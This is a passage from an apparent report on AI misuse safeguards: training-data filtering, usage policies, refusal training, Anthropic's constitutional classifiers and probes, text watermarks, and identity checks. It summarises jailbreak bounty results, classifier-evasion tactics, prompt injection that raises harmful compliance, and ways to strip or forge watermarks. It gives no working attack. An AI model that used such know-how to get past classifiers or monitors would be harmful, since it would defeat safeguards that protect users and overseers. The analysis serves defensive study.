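To keep two kinds of image apart, a developer must know what each dataset contains, which is harder when outsiders collected the data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) covers this "provenance gap" and datasheets for datasets. A datasheet accompanies a dataset and states who collected it, where it came from, what it contains and what problems its makers know about. Lineage records trace what happened to the data afterwards.

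Although these records don't remove any data, developers can use them to reject a risky source before training, or to notice that adding a second dataset would combine images of children with adult sexual content. If someone later finds abuse material in a dataset, the records can show which models were trained on it.

Developers have disclosed little about their own filtering. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned removing harmful content from training data, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, how they had done it or how they had judged the result. Moonshot's before-and-after scores are more informative, although Maier notes that its announcement gives no information about the training data. Outsiders can see that the filtering had an effect but can't check what the company missed.

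Publishing everything used to build a filter for hazardous biology would defeat the filter's purpose, because the examples of dangerous text could teach a model what the filter had kept from it. Researchers must therefore apply for access to the WMDP biology documents that O'Brien and colleagues used for their word list. *Deep Ignorance* released its models and code but, as a precaution, not its dataset of filtered pretraining data. If getting good text is the main obstacle to retraining, such restrictions help the filter last. They protect new laboratory results better than material on public websites, which others can collect again.

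### What filtering takes from legitimate users

Filtering a subject out of the training data affects a vaccine researcher and an attacker about equally when they need help with that subject. The filter's Targetedness Ratio within the subject is about 1, so removing it, like withdrawing a whole system, is worthwhile only if the subject does more harm than good in users' hands. That may be true of a few techniques for making a virus more dangerous, but it is much less likely for virology as a whole, or for finding software flaws, where defenders need the same skills as attackers.

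Rathi and Radford accept that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses. They suggest that a company hosting a model could offer the filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users, without training the second from scratch. In their experiments, most of the effect of filtering appeared early in training, which suggests that a developer could add the missing material back fairly efficiently, but that doing so would still be expensive for an adversary. O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping the knowledge outside the model, in a database that the provider connects only for trusted users. Neither arrangement helps a defender who has downloaded an open-weight model and has no special access.

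Filtering out too little is harder to correct than filtering out too much. If a developer discovers after training that the filter missed something important, they can try to suppress the knowledge, but such repairs are easily undone. The dependable remedy is to filter the data again and train a new model from scratch. If the old model's weights were released openly, copies of it will still be in circulation. Developers therefore have a reason to filter broadly, which disadvantages legitimate users.

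### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A chatbot that can search the web might find such a text itself. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even with the abstract, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. But no combination they tested withstood both retraining and supplied text.

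The researchers point out that people who can search for the information don't need a model to find it, which limits how much the model helps. Their questions were also easy for a non-expert who had the abstract. The result therefore shows that a filtered model can read a short text about an unfamiliar subject. The experiment didn't test whether the model could work out a long procedure from dozens of scattered papers, which would be much harder.

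More capable models may overcome the gaps left by filtering, or may learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility and want filtering to be used alongside other safeguards. They expect filtering to remain useful even then, because a model that lacks the knowledge would have to reason at length about the problem. On a hosted service, that reasoning would give a classifier more text from which to detect the user's intent.

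## Usage policies, refusals and filters

Filtering the training data takes an ability away from everyone. A provider that hosts its model can instead keep the ability and restrict how people use it. The provider first writes a rule, such as a ban on sexual images of real people who haven't agreed to them. To enforce it, the provider has to decide how the model should respond to prohibited requests, train the model to respond that way, and run classifiers to catch what the training misses.

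### What the written rules cover

A usage policy is part of the contract between a provider and its users. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, went through the policies of 30 developers line by line and found 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy listed 69 of them, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates listed six.

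Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 of the 30 policies, harm to children in 21 and weapons in only seven. Klyman suspected that some developers were responding more to political and reputational risk than to any assessment of harm. All 30 policies also banned unlawful content in general, so the gaps were somewhat smaller than these counts suggest. On sexual content, Adept, DeepSeek and Together had fairly broad bans, whereas Meta and Mistral prohibited only material related to prostitution or sexual violence. Under the narrower policies, a fake nude of a colleague would be banned only if another rule covered it, such as one on harassment or privacy.

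OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban non-consensual intimate content and the use of a person's likeness without consent where it could pass as authentic. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* bans making, sharing or threatening to share non-consensual intimate images, as well as building tools to produce them. It also bans all sexually explicit content, so consent rarely affects whether an image is allowed on Anthropic's products.

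Klyman found much less information about enforcement. Of 14 developers that had supplied transparency reports, ten gave some general details, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they explained their decisions. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Disclosure has since improved a little. OpenAI's policy now offers an appeal, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That total doesn't show how many violations went unnoticed or how many bans were mistakes.

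Strict rules also block useful work. Klyman gives the examples of a charity that helps drug users reduce their risks and sex workers who want to make images of themselves. If the rules stop sex workers from doing so, Klyman argues, non-consensual images may come to dominate the market for their likenesses. Researchers who test safeguards face a similar problem, since none of the seven major developers covered by a study Klyman cites gave them a comprehensive exemption. OpenAI still prohibits unsolicited safety testing, and Anthropic prohibits attempts to bypass its safeguards without permission.

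### From a rule to a refusal

After banning a use, a developer still has to decide how the model should respond to requests. OpenAI covers this in the Model Spec, a behaviour specification first published in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the specification sets out what the company expects of the model, and the usage policies what it expects of people.

The specification separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which users can. For example, a hard rule bars help with making a bomb, but users can override the default against abuse by asking the model to make fun of them. For requests near a boundary, the document gives sample prompts, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable reply. In one, the model should help plan a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification.

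Anyone writing a specification therefore has to consider that it could lead to too many refusals as well as too few. For the ban on sexual images, they would have to decide whether it covers life drawing, medical illustrations, beach holiday photographs and invented people who happen to look like a celebrity.

Refusal training builds these decisions into the model's weights. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same prompt, and the training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they prefer. If they keep choosing a polite refusal over a picture or description of a named actress undressed, the model will tend to refuse similar prompts it has never seen. This training can closely follow the written rules. Klyman notes that the risks Meta wanted to reduce by training Llama 2 this way corresponded to the prohibitions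 in the model's usage policy.

A model trained on examples of a rule learns a tendency, and may not apply it where the people who wrote the rule would. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow its specification for their behavior. Training can lag behind changes to the text or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. No training covers every situation that millions of users create. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently when the situation changes.

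### Checking the prompt and the picture

Some users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Classifiers help because a prompt that overcomes the model's refusal still has to get past a separate program. An input classifier checks the prompt before the model responds, and an output classifier checks the response before the user sees it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how an image generator combines these checks. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a version without clothes. A language model first compares the request with the policy and can refuse it before it reaches the image generator. A monitor, another model OpenAI trained to reason about its content rules, then examines the words and photograph together, since either might be harmless alone. If the request still gets through, the monitor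 examines the finished picture and can withhold it.

OpenAI tested this system with prompts it had written to provoke forbidden images. In the sexual category, the filters blocked 89.1% of the prompts and another 10.4% led to a harmless picture. For the remaining 0.52%, a forbidden image would have reached the user. In the hateful category, 87.7% of the prompts led to a harmless picture and the filters blocked only 11.9%, so protection against sexual images depends much more on the filters than protection against hateful ones. The sexual category doesn't separate real people from invented ones. The test also contained no ordinary requests, so it could not measure false positives.

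OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports how often the video generator's filters stopped forbidden videos and how often they wrongly stopped acceptable ones. OpenAI made the videos with a version of the model that lacked refusal training, then checked which ones the filters stopped. Among videos involving nudity or sexual content and a real person's likeness, the filters stopped 98.4% of the forbidden ones and 2.4% of the acceptable ones. A 2.4% error rate across all requests would annoy many people, but these prompts came from testers who were trying to provoke violations, so even the acceptable videos were probably closer to breaking the rules than most.

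Filters can't detect whether someone has consented to appear in a video, so at launch Sora 2 blocked videos of real people unless they were users who had opted in through a feature for controlling their own likeness.

### Anthropic's filters for weapons questions

Anthropic has published much more detailed tests of text filters that guard against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't allowed. It allows explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. They had a language model write prompts and answers for each category, then translated and paraphrased them and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples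 and a stock of harmless ones.

After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore still read an answer as the model writes it.

The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a subject. Universal jailbreaks worried the team more than occasional lapses because an amateur trying to make a weapon would need many reliable answers. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed Claude answering all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the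 prototype refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to use.

A more practical version covered only chemical weapons. The team tested it with automatically generated attacks, including types absent from the classifiers' training data. Refusal training alone blocked 14% of the attacks, and the system with classifiers blocked more than 95%. The team had discarded any attack that failed against a model with no safety training, so the 14% doesn't measure how often Claude would refuse a direct request for a nerve agent.

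In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. They increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. People with chemistry questions were more likely to notice the false positives. Classifiers built the same way under a wider rule, covering the prototype's full range of weapons, wrongly refused more traffic, about 1.74%.

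Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week in which the company let the public attack the system. For the first five days, none of the 339 participants got through all eight questions. By the end four had, one with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and updated the classifiers to block the methods that had worked.

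### Reading the model's internal activity

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that checking the prompt and the answer separately can miss a harmful exchange when each looks harmless on its own. Disguising an exchange this way can also make the model perform worse. Two of the attacks the team tried cut its score on advanced science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. But the loss varied so much that the team expected attackers to find disguises that reduced performance less.

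The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it to check every exchange and pass on only the suspicious ones. A false alarm at this first stage wastes a little computing power but doesn't cause a refusal, so the team could make the cheaper classifier very sensitive.

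A probe is cheaper still. While a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to choose the next token. A probe turns them into a score:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Most of the computation is already done by the time the probe runs. Using Google's open Gemma models as an example, the team calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

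The labels in the training data apply to whole exchanges, which makes a probe difficult to train. A harmful answer may begin with two harmless paragraphs, and the probe could learn to flag those as well. The researchers therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it.

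Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that probes, which read a model's internal activity, are harder to fool because an attacker has less control over that activity than over the final answer. Probes and separate classifiers also tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, a probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then blocks or allows those exchanges based on a weighted average of the two scores.

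The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
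| Separate input and output classifiers (the older design) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

These tests counted weaknesses, not the share of attacks blocked, so the results can't be compared with the 95% from 2025. The counts are also small. At the older design's rate, the testers would have found about four weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. They found one, which is encouraging but may be partly luck. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the reward programme found some for the version without a probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

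The saving in computing is much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1%, down from 23.7%. The company also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, or around one query in 2,000. This seems to overstate the improvement, because the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic when the team rebuilt it for comparison, which makes the drop about a third. Anthropic ran all these tests on its own product, and they cover a subject that interests few users. A filter against fraud or hacking would have to handle far more legitimate requests that resemble the forbidden ones.

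### Why the filters sit with the provider

On a hosted service, a user can't switch off the provider's filters or route a request around them. They also act before the harm is done, since an output filter stops a fake nude from reaching even the person who asked for it.

A provider that learns of a new jailbreak can also quickly retrain one classifier on its own computers, and the change applies to every user at once. With Anthropic's method, staff can add a category to the constitution, generate new examples and train the classifier on them without changing the much larger model it protects.

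Usage policies are harder to enforce when one company develops a model and another hosts it. In 2024, Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, including Amazon, and their usage policies differed considerably. Klyman found little evidence that such hosts had built the tools to enforce each developer's rules.

### The same words from different people

A filter can't distinguish a hired security tester from an attacker who asks the same question about a network, however well it interprets the request. Anthropic's policy allows security testing only if the system's owner has authorised it. The tester could mention their contract in the prompt, but an attacker could claim to have one too, and the filter can't check.

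If 990 testers and ten attackers send the same question, a filter based only on the question has to allow all of them or block all of them. A better classifier wouldn't help, because there is no difference for it to detect. The provider can only decide whether the answer would help the attackers do more harm than the testers would do good. That decision is easy for a step in making a nerve agent, but usually not for a common software flaw, because the testers need the answer to fix it.

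Marketing emails raise the same difficulty. A shop and a criminal who wants its customers' passwords might both ask for a message warning that loyalty points expire on Friday and inviting customers to log in through a link. Both providers' policies ban the criminal's version, but as in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, the model never sees the harmful part, which here is the page behind the link.

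Anthropic tells its users that a blocked request doesn't necessarily mean they have broken the policy. It lets security professionals and life scientists apply for adjusted safeguards. Both companies also monitor accounts for signs of misuse that a single request wouldn't reveal.

Sexual images of real people are usually an easier case because a provider can refuse them all, but some pictures are sexual only to the person who asked for them. In *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, Willison reports that the journalist Katie Notopoulos had chosen a setting in Sora 2 that let anyone make videos with her likeness, and a stranger made one in which she appeared pregnant. She recognised it as fetish content when she saw that the stranger's profile contained only videos of women with large, pregnant bellies. Willison doubted that any classifier could protect people from this, given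 how many fetishes there are.

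## Watermarks added during generation

A watermark leaves a signal in the output for a platform moderator, journalist or teacher to find later, but it doesn't block requests the way a filter does.

The generator has to add the watermark because it controls the choices that carry it. A platform that receives a finished text doesn't know whether a person or a model wrote it, so it doesn't know which texts to mark. In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, Goedecke (2026) considers an alternative in which the provider adds nothing and later runs a suspicious text through its models to see how well their predictions match. Goedecke rejects this because people sometimes write the way a model does, which would produce too many false positives, and because running every model on every text would cost too much. A watermark should produce fewer false positives because people are much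 less likely to reproduce a secret pattern by accident.

The provider therefore adds the watermark, but it mostly benefits people who may never have dealt with the provider. The watermark is useless to them unless they can have content checked for it.

### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple method for watermarking text. At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. Before the pick, a program uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token.

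Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and", and gives "overcast" and "grey" a 50% chance each of coming next. If only "overcast" is green, the boost the team used in its main test raises that word's chance to 88%. After "Barack", however, a model may give "Obama" a 99.9% chance, which stays above 99% even if "Obama" is red and every other token is green. The watermark therefore mostly affects word choices that matter little to the reader, and it is weak in text with few such choices. The team's first version banned red tokens, which could have prevented the model from writing "Obama".

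The detector doesn't need the model. With the key, it can recreate the lists for each position in the text and count the green tokens. It then calculates:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here *g* is the number of green tokens, *T* is the number of tokens checked, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The numerator is how many more green tokens there are than chance would produce, and the denominator is the usual size of chance variation.

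With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If the detector finds 130, z is about 4.2, a score that unmarked text would reach roughly once in 90,000 tries. If 13 tokens in a 20-token message are green, the share is the same, 65%, but z is only about 1.3. Roughly one unmarked message in 11 would score that high, so the result doesn't establish that the message is watermarked.

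### Short messages

A text has to be four times as long to double its z-score. If 65% of the tokens are green, a text needs about 180 tokens to reach a z-score of 4, the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use. Many scam messages and social media comments are much shorter.

A stronger watermark can be detected in a shorter text. If 80% of a text's tokens are green, about 45 tokens are enough to reach the detection threshold. But a stronger boost to green tokens also pushes the model further from the words it would otherwise have chosen. The team tested the detector on about 500 texts of 200 tokens each, in which an average of about 160 tokens were green. It caught 98.4% of them, and most of those it missed were predictable, such as passages the model had memorised.

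A platform could also combine several messages from one account. Ten different messages, each with 13 green tokens out of 20, make 130 out of 200, and z rises from 1.3 to 4.2. This would do little against the school-trip fraudster if the payment request went out as a text, because every parent would receive nearly the same words. A repeated phrase gets the same colours each time, so further copies add no evidence.

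Repetition can also cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a journalist's article that uses the name 30 times will collect 30 green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend that the detector count a repeated phrase only once.

### Scanning 100 million posts

Unmarked text scores above 4 about three times in 100,000. A false flag is therefore unlikely when someone checks a single document, but a platform that scanned 100 million unmarked posts would wrongly flag about 3,000.

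This matters more when fewer posts are marked. Suppose the platform also carries a million marked posts, all long enough for the detector to catch 98.4% of them. The detector would correctly flag 984,000 posts, and only 0.3% of its flags would be wrong. With only 1,000 marked posts, it would correctly flag 984, and three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

The platform could raise the threshold to about 5.6 and expect one false flag in 100 million posts. A text with 65% green tokens would then need about 350 of them, so the detector would miss more marked posts. A 20-token post couldn't reach the new threshold even if every token were green. Each provider has its own key, so a platform that looked for ten providers' watermarks would run ten tests on each post and get roughly ten times as many false flags.

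All these figures assume that each token in human writing is green independently of the others, like a coin toss. Real writing doesn't fully meet that assumption, and Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) warn in *Watermarking* that unmarked human text may overlap statistically with machine output. A platform would have to measure the error rate on its own users' posts. Until then, it would be safer to treat a flag as a reason for a closer look than as grounds for closing an account.

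### SynthID and marks in other media

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, which Google uses for images, audio, text and video. Unlike the green list, the text version chooses tokens through a knockout tournament. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) explains that the model first draws several candidates for the next token using its ordinary probabilities, so a likely word may come up more than once. In each round of the tournament, every candidate gets a 0 or a 1, determined by a secret key and the last few tokens. A 1 beats a 0, and ties are broken at random. With two keys, for example, there are four candidates and two rounds.

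The winning words tend to have more 1s than chance would produce. The detector averages these values over the whole text and checks whether the result is clearly above one half. Every candidate is a word the model might have picked anyway, and averaged over all possible keys, each word is as likely as it would be without the watermark. To preserve these probabilities, the system leaves a choice unmarked if the same few tokens have already appeared in the text.

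Images have more room for a hidden signal because, as Goedecke points out, they contain noise that people can't see. *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) describes two approaches. Some systems slightly alter the finished picture. Others put a pattern into the random noise an image generator starts from, which spreads the mark through the picture and helps it survive small changes. Audio watermarks similarly use differences too faint for listeners to notice.

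OpenAI also uses SynthID for its images, according to *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026). Because the mark is in the content, it can remain when someone copies a picture without its signed metadata. If the school-trip fraudster's voice tool marked its recordings, the mark would reach the parents with the message, but someone would still need a detector to find it.

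### Secret keys and public checks

Most providers keep the key secret and run the detector themselves, so anyone who wants a text or picture checked has to send it to the provider and trust the answer. Providers could instead publish the detector for anyone to run, but Ko and Kim explain that attackers can use a public detector to refine a forgery until it passes. They also cite research in which attackers copied a watermark from a single image onto others. A forged mark could make a genuine photograph of a crime look AI-generated. For text, ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* reports that SynthID-Text is hard to forge, unlike some earlier schemes.

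Ko and Kim propose making public watermark checks safer by adding a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the generator followed the marking procedure with a valid key but doesn't reveal the key. A forger who has only the public detector can't produce this proof. But each proof takes an estimated 17 seconds to make and applies only to the exact pixels of one image. Platforms can still look for the watermark in altered copies that circulate online, such as resized ones, but can't use the original proof to check them.

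Keeping the key secret makes it hard for outsiders to confirm that a provider marks its text at all. In September 2026, Desyatirikov tried a published test on Claude Fable 5.1, whose text Anthropic said was marked. The test repeatedly prompts a model to complete a sentence with one of four words, because a watermark should favour certain words after certain endings. It detected no mark in any of ten set-ups.

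A redesigned test found a strong pattern in Fable and very little in two Claude models that were not watermarked at the time. By November, Anthropic had listed both Claude models as watermarked, and the pattern had appeared in one but not the other. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation, but an open model without a watermark had produced a shift of the same size, and Fable's many refusals had spoiled the planned comparison. Only Anthropic's own detector could establish whether the pattern is a watermark.

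### Anthropic's and Mistral's watermarks

Anthropic announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (14 August 2026) that future Claude models would mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. The company is adding the mark to comply with a new EU duty to mark AI output, but applies it worldwide. The mark contains no information about the user, so an investigator who finds one can tell that Claude was probably involved but not who was using it.

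By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 marked models, including many released before August. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable under some settings. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also get marked text. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) says users can't switch the mark off.

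The detector is much less widely available. Anthropic offers it as a private preview to regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, along with some companies that must check their own output. Members of the public, such as a parent who receives a suspicious message, can't use it.

Mistral, a French AI company, introduced its own marking on 2 December 2026. Its *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* explains that the mark is always on in Vibe, the company's assistant, even when Vibe runs another company's model. For customers who build their own products through the API or Mistral's Studio, marking is off unless they turn it on, because Mistral says some of them may prefer a different marking system. However, someone who uses the API to write scam messages has no reason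 to turn the mark on.

Mistral also has a web page where anyone can check a text or file. It may flag an entire document when only part of it is AI-generated, and the company acknowledges that the detector can miss marked text and flag unmarked text.

Google is less clear about which text it watermarks. In August, a developer building a game on Gemini asked in a forum thread, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* Google's overview mentioned text watermarks only for the Gemini app and website, and the developer had found no definitive statement about the API.

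### Edited text and unmarked generators

Changing a word in a marked text can remove one green token and also disturb the next, because the next token's list depended on the original word. For the strict version of the green list, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that removing the mark from a long text would require changing roughly a quarter of the tokens or more. Softer marks would take fewer changes to remove. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that SynthID's text mark survives mild edits but weakens considerably after thorough rewriting or translation. Delbianco and colleagues state that no strong watermark can withstand an attacker who keeps adapting.

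Ordinary use can also hide a mark. If someone places the 200-token passage with 130 green tokens in a report with 1,800 tokens of their own, the whole document will have about 1,030 green tokens out of 2,000. Its z is 1.3, no higher than the 20-token message's. The detector could examine each passage separately, but running more tests would produce more false matches.

Anthropic replies that light editing probably won't remove its mark completely, and that if someone replaces every word, it is arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. This is a reasonable answer in a dispute about who wrote an essay but a poor one for misuse, because a fraudulent payment request does the same damage after a rewrite. A better defence of watermarks is that many misusers won't bother to remove them. Most of the misusers Marchal and colleagues counted used only the tools' ordinary capabilities, although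 few of them had a watermark to avoid.

Someone misusing AI can also choose a generator that adds no mark, such as an open-weight model run without a watermark. A missing mark is therefore no evidence that a person made something, and a platform that presented unmarked posts as authentic would help the most careful deceivers. Platforms can still learn from the marks they find, for instance that the eyewitness reports on a group of new profiles all came from the same company's model.

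### Honest users with marked text

Mike Masnick objects in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) that a yes-or-no watermark groups deceptive uses with legitimate ones, such as help for disabled people or people writing in a second language. Anthropic confirms that its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

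In *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, Bergmann (2026) replies that the fear of a "scarlet letter" on everyone who uses AI rests on a misunderstanding of the method, because the strength of the signal may also show how much Claude contributed. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a letter, it chooses so few words that a detector may find nothing.

This reply works for proofreading but not for translation. If a tenant writes a complaint in Portuguese and asks Claude to translate it into English, Claude chooses every word of the English text. The watermark would be as strong as in a fake complaint written by Claude. Readers would need other evidence to tell the two apart, and a rule that rejected all watermarked complaints would mostly hurt people who need help with English.

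### Side effects on answers

Nemecek and colleagues found that the most prominent public objection to Claude's watermark was that it would inevitably make generated code worse. Anthropic responds that the watermark can change almost nothing where only one token is correct, so it mostly appears in places such as code comments. The company saw no effect on content, creativity or readability in its own tests. It also cites a Google experiment in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini answers.

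Findings on factual accuracy are more mixed. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) found that accuracy on medical tests barely fell for most of the watermarks and open-weight models it covered. For models that reason before answering, it recommends watermarking only the final answer. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) found that watermarks can cause factual errors. It doesn't argue against watermarking, but recommends extra testing where facts are critical.

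User ratings also give little information about how a model handles rare, harmful requests. In September 2026, Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* reported tests of SynthID-Text on six models. Lasso, which sells AI security products, compared each model's answers with and without the watermark. The watermark changed which harmful requests some models refused and which tools they used when acting as agents. The effect depended on the model and the watermarking key. Average scores could hide it, because models answered some requests they had refused without the watermark and refused others they had answered.

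The changes matter more under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. *Watermarking IA* (Blanco, 2026) reports Lasso's figures for Google's Gemma-3-27b, which show the share of answers that changed rising from 6.0% to 23.5% under prompt injection. Compliance with harmful requests rose by as much as 12.5 percentage points.

A watermark designed to preserve the model's probabilities can still affect whether the model refuses a request. It preserves those probabilities only on average over all possible keys, and a provider doesn't use all possible keys. If a model refuses a certain request nine times in ten, the outcome may depend on whether its answer begins with "Sorry" or "Sure". A particular key can make "Sure" more likely after that request.

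Earlier academic work suggests the same. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, tested the green list and a second method from the same family as Claude's. Under the second method, refusals of harmless requests by one small model, Phi-3-Mini, rose by 43.5%. Another model, Qwen2-7B, refused fewer harmless requests but gave 3.9% more unsafe answers. Most of the damage disappeared when the models wrote two to four watermarked answers and a separate model chose the best. But writing several answers takes more computing power, which would remove one advantage of watermarks, that they otherwise add almost nothing to the price of an answer.

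These experiments don't show how Anthropic's watermark affects Claude, which is a much larger model with its own settings and keys. If Claude fails to refuse a request, its classifiers still check for some of the most dangerous answers. Because the effect varies with the key, a provider would have to repeat its safety tests with the watermark on, using the key it intends to deploy, and compare the answers request by request.

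## Identity checks, rate limits and bans

A watermark can show that a model probably wrote a text, but not who asked for it. The provider can often find out, because it usually records which account sent each request.

An account's history lets the provider compare a request with the user's earlier ones. The account may also lead to a real person, whom a victim can sue or the police can question. If the provider closes the account, the user may lose a paid subscription or months of saved work.

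Daepp and colleagues found in interviews that the fear of losing something restrained many Indian creators. Balram Vishwakarma, who had turned a popular Instagram page into a marketing career, told them that clients would stop hiring him if they caught him doing anything shady. Founders of several AI start-ups had turned down requests they considered unethical because they feared legal trouble. Such fears restrained troll groups and content farms much less, since they can delete an account's old posts, rename it and carry on. The risk of losing an account is therefore a weak deterrent if its owner can easily replace it.

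### From an email address to a vetted organisation

How easily someone can replace an account depends largely on what the provider asks for. An email address is the weakest check, since anyone can get another for free in a few minutes. It lets the provider send warnings but reveals little about who the user is. A phone number costs a little more, and in many countries the seller must record the buyer's identity. But the AI provider sees only the number, and someone who wants many accounts can buy many numbers.

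A payment card is stronger because the bank has normally checked its customer's identity, and the AI provider benefits from that check without doing its own. If a victim complains, investigators can trace the account through the card to a person. Daepp and colleagues recommend building on existing systems in this way. They give the example of ElevenLabs, where Indian fact-checkers saw voice cloning with the company's software decline after it introduced a $1 monthly fee. They connect the decline to Indian law, under which a fake recording of someone can lead to a defamation charge, and to other studies in which members of sexual deepfake communities worried about prosecution.

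The fee probably affected casual misusers most. Technologists in the same interviews described avoiding commercial restrictions by running open models on their own computers. A fraudster with a stolen card also has less to fear from payment records, which lead to the card's owner.

A service can use a government ID and a selfie to check someone's identity without going through a bank. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks for an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. It doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs. The selfie makes a stolen document less useful, because the person in front of the camera has to match the photograph. Another company, Persona Identities, runs the check, which typically takes less than five minutes.

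Anthropic doesn't ask everyone for ID, but it may ask when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described a narrower purpose in June 2026, saying the policy applied to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal.

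Vetting an organisation takes the most work. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that OpenAI introduced a check for organisations in April 2025 as a condition of using its advanced models through the API. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now covers businesses and individuals, and some products require both checks. A business may have to provide its legal name, registered address, tax or registration number, official documents and proof that the applicant can act for it. OpenAI may compare these with public records.

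OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and may block people who try to verify more. Without this rule, someone could use one passport to verify many accounts. Verifying a business doesn't identify the employee using the account, so the provider has to rely on the company to know its own staff, much as it relies on a bank to know who holds a card.

### Estimating a user's age

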